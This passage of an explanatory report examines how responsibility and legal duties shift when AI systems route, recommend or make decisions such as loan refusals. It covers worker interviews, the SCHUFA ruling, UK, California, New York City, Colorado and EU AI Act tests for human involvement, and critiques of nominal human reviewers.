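| *Manager*: sets the schedule or the expected choice | Any departure from it | The criteria behind repeated patterns, and people to discuss them with |

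The loan staff had the widest gap between what they controlled and what they answered for. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had misjudged these cases, but they had few ways to correct it.

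Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain accountable for an outcome after authority over it has shifted to a system. It resembles Elish's crumple zone but can occur without a disaster, as it did for these workers in ordinary conversations with customers.

Formally, the recruiting director's system only made recommendations, as the doctors' systems did. But his colleagues expected him to follow it, and he said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". For the doctors, checking and overruling the system was a normal part of the job. Two systems can therefore be used at the same step in a decision chain but leave people with very different amounts of freedom, depending on who has to justify a disagreement.

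Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Almost every role also came from a single field, with assistants in healthcare and arbiters in banking, so the doctors' wishes may reflect medicine more than the system's role. The researchers didn't interview customers, designers or the executives who chose the systems, some of whom might have described the workers' freedom differently. The bank could test part of the explanation by giving half its branches a way to add facts and reopen a refusal, then comparing how well staff in both groups can explain decisions to applicants.

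### Dividing responsibility at the bank

Lee and colleagues advise organisations to ask, before they deploy a system, where in the chain it will sit, who will be accountable for its output, and what those people will need. The table's answers for the bank are meant to match each person's duties to what that person can know and change.

| What the system does | Designers | Managers | Front-line staff |
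|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers, filters or routes | Record what the system leaves out | Answer for the cases nobody reads, and audit a sample | Answer only for the files they receive |
| Writes options or summaries | Disclose what the list or summary can't include | Answer for the range of options | Answer for their choice, and report missing options |
| Recommends | State where the advice is unreliable | Answer for the cut-off and the time per file, and protect reasoned overrides | Answer for their judgement, if they had time and evidence to form one |
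| Decides | Supply reasons that staff can pass on | Answer for the decisions as if they had signed them | Explain decisions and send doubtful ones back |
| Acts under supervision | Limit what the system can do, and make its actions reversible where possible | Answer for the goals they set and the methods they failed to rule out | Answer for stepping in when a warning reaches them in time |

The dispute about the responsibility gap matters most in the last row. Someone who accepts Matthias's argument might not let an agent choose its own methods, or might have the bank compensate anyone the agent harms without establishing who was at fault. Someone who rejects it would want a named manager to accept the risk before the agent starts. The bank could name a manager and also compensate people whether or not she did anything wrong.

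In the electrician's case, the officer made the decision after the system gave a recommendation. She should answer for how she used the four minutes she had, but the manager should answer for that limit, and the committee for the cut-off. The developers should answer for the missing medical information only if they didn't tell the bank it was missing. The bank should give the electrician a new decision, and it can do so before anyone has worked out who was to blame.

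## When does the law treat a system's part as the decision?

Several laws give people rights when an AI system makes an important decision about them, but the laws differ on how much the system has to do before those rights apply. Some apply only if nobody takes a real part in the decision, while others apply whenever the system's output noticeably affects the result. So the electrician's rights after he was refused the loan depend on where he lives and, in some places, on what the loan officer did in the four minutes she spent on his file.

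The table lists six laws, roughly from the most demanding test to the least.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Part the system must play |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated processing is the sole basis of the decision |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | The same | Nobody has meaningful involvement |
| California's privacy rules | Lending, housing, jobs, education and healthcare | The system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
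| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | The output substantially assists or replaces human discretion |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Lending, jobs, housing and other important services | The output materially influences the decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed purposes, including credit scoring | The system's maker intends it for a listed purpose, and no exemption applies |

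### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions if the organisation needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

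The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that supplied the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

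The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also had to have a significant effect on the applicant. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

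The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The applicant would then usually be unable to get the explanation they had a right to.

The judgment does not set a percentage at which a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Even if the hypothetical bank's officers refused almost everyone the model recommended refusing, they might have refused most of those applicants anyway. A bank that has randomly withheld the recommendation from some files could show a court how many refusals the recommendation caused.

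It is also unclear how far SCHUFA applies to a bank that builds its own model. The bank has the information that the lender in SCHUFA lacked, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. But the court's main reasoning depends on the score's "determining role" in granting credit, and an in-house score can have that role too.

### What counts as human involvement?

For an in-house model, much depends on what the officer does. Under guidelines on automated decisions that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement.

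Britain adopted a similar idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting whether they will repay a loan. Ministers can add detail through regulations. British courts may consider SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the EU's court decided it after Britain left the EU.

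Once a decision counts as automated, British law is more permissive than the EU's version. It generally allows such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, stricter limits apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. The electrician's illness explains his missed payments, but the bank will probably need his explicit consent to add medical information to a fully automated system. Having an officer consider the hospital letter may be simpler.

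California's rules on automated decision-making technology are more specific about the reviewer. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. A system "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must

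- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

If the officer clicks "confirm" after ten seconds, she might meet the conditions on knowledge and authority but not the one on analysis. A separate California law from September 2026 concerns firing by AI alone and raises the same question of how much a person must do before a dismissal is no longer the system's decision.

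### Tests of weight and influence

New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, can apply even if a person takes a real part in the decision. The city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only factor, has more weight than any other single factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion people have reached. Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

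A score's weight is not the same as its influence on the decision. Suppose an employer adds up three equally weighted scores out of 100, one from software and two from interviewers.

| | Software | Interviewer 1 | Interviewer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 230 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 80 | 80 | 210 |

Both interviewers prefer B, but A gets the job because the software's scores vary more than theirs. The employer could argue that the tool isn't covered, since all factors have equal weight and nobody had reached a conclusion before adding up the scores. A rule based on how often the software changes who gets the job would cover this employer.

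Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. The areas covered include lending, and the outputs covered include predictions, recommendations and classifications, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 act due to take effect that June. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

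### The EU AI Act: purpose first

In Colorado, material influence brings a system under the law. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same phrase to define an exception. A system intended for a listed purpose is normally high-risk, but a lack of material influence can take it out of that class. The system's maker, which the Act calls the provider, has to assess this before putting the system on the market or into service.

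According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The provider can claim an exemption only if the system performs one of four kinds of task.

| Exempt task | Example from the draft | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
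| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
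| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions a caseworker needs | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The draft says these exemptions must be read narrowly. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the parts count as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

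One of the draft's examples seems too generous. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the caseworker also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But in the experiment on product reviews, people who read an AI summary first were more strongly influenced by it, even though they also saw the reviews. A summary can therefore affect the substance of a decision even when the caseworker meets the example's condition.

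None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, and the bank's model does this when it uses personal records to predict whether someone will repay. The electrician's self-employment probably makes no difference, since the European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons. The draft leaves out systems that assess a small business using only business data, but the bank's model also considers how the electrician handled his own debts.

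Profiling can also rule out an exemption for a system that checks staff. Under the draft, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions can't have an exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The bank's software may therefore not qualify if it starts to rate loan officers as well as comparing their past decisions.

The credit-scoring category excludes some tools that banks use, including systems mainly intended to detect fraud, to value collateral, or to help applicants complete a form when the system plays no part in the credit assessment. Sending the estimate from the bank's existing model to the fraud team wouldn't be enough to exclude the model, because its purpose would still be to predict repayment.

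### What the AI Act asks of overseers

High-risk systems remain legal, but they have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
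- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The bank would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious problems and tell applicants that it uses the system. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision with significant effects. The electrician could use this right even if an officer made the final decision, so it covers some refusals that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't.

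Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per file or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. An officer can be well aware of automation bias and still have only four minutes to review a file. McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply with the requirement for a human overseer, or how anyone will enforce it (*AI's human in the loop means you*).

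### When the EU rules apply

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring and other listed purposes from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates apply even if the technical standards that companies are waiting for arrive late.

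A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have separate deadlines. The bank could therefore install its model in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it makes no significant design changes. This gives the bank a reason to delay improvements and may lead to disputes over whether retraining a model on recent loans is a significant change.

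The guidelines on classification are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

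### The loan system at three positions

Suppose the bank lends in all of these places and uses its model in one of three ways. The model might only sort applications into those that get a four-minute check and those that get a full reading, while an officer makes every decision. It might recommend refusal to an officer who has four minutes per file. Or it might refuse applicants without human involvement. The table shows the result of each test, assuming the test covers the bank's loans.

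| Test | Routes applications | Recommends refusal | Refuses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not met | Met if the estimate largely determines the result, or if her review is a formality | Met |
| UK | Probably not met | Met if her involvement isn't meaningful | Met |
| California | Probably not met | Met if she doesn't analyse the file | Met |
| New York City | Probably not met | Met if the recommendation outweighs every other factor | Met |
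| Colorado | Possibly met, if the quick check changes results | Probably met | Met |
| EU AI Act | Met | Met | Met |

Local Law 144 doesn't cover loans, and California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law. Colorado has special provisions for creditors (Holland & Knight, 2026).

All six tests give the same result when the model refuses people alone. Their results differ most for routing, where the AI Act applies because the model still evaluates creditworthiness. If the bank instead sorted applications by the type of loan requested, the software would probably be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. A filter that rejects 440 applicants before anyone reads their files belongs in the last column, whatever the bank calls it, because it refuses those applicants automatically.

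The answer in the middle column can change even when the software stays the same. If the bank gives the officer 20 minutes and lets her phone applicants, the same recommendation may no longer count as an automated decision under the GDPR or under the law in Britain or California. Both cases are treated the same under the AI Act, since the model's purpose hasn't changed.

### Do these laws reward a nominal reviewer?

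A legal test that depends on human involvement gives organisations a reason to involve a person as little as the test allows. At a bank that receives 1,000 applications a week, checking each one for four minutes takes 67 hours, while clicking "confirm" on each after ten seconds takes less than three. If a regulator can't tell the two apart, the bank can avoid the rules on automated decisions by doing only the second.

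Ben Green makes a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let the agencies and companies behind it shift responsibility to front-line staff.

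The evidence on reviewers supports much of Green's first claim, although reviewers don't perform equally badly everywhere. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Green's argument is strongest where reviewers have little time and no information of their own.

When employers judge for themselves whether a law covers them, few may publish the documents it requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. The students found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

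The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city could reduce the uncertainty by requiring employers to register any tool they use but consider exempt, and to give their reasons, as the EU AI Act does.

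Defenders of human involvement can reply that the law doesn't have to accept a signature as proof of review. California's requirement to analyse the relevant information would probably exclude reviewers like the Cigna doctors, who had the authority to reject the software's suggestions but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Regulators could check such cases using time logs, but this wouldn't catch an officer who keeps a file open for four minutes without reading it, and requiring a minimum review time would encourage officers to do that.

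Another approach is to make legal duties depend on the system's purpose or influence, so that an organisation cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. The AI Act and Colorado's law both do this to some extent. But they also cover systems that work well under careful supervision, so organisations have less legal reason to pay for it. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring competent overseers for every high-risk system.

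Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval. A private bank has no equivalent of democratic approval, but a regulator could ask it for the same evidence, including how many known errors its officers catch when working at their normal pace.

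A requirement like that would need careful wording, because a minimum override rate would push officers to reject good recommendations, whereas a test containing known errors would reward them only for rejecting bad ones. Small lenders might struggle to pay for reliable tests, although several could share a set of old applications. If a bank's officers caught hardly any of the errors, the regulator could treat the bank's refusals as automated decisions, even though an officer had signed every one.
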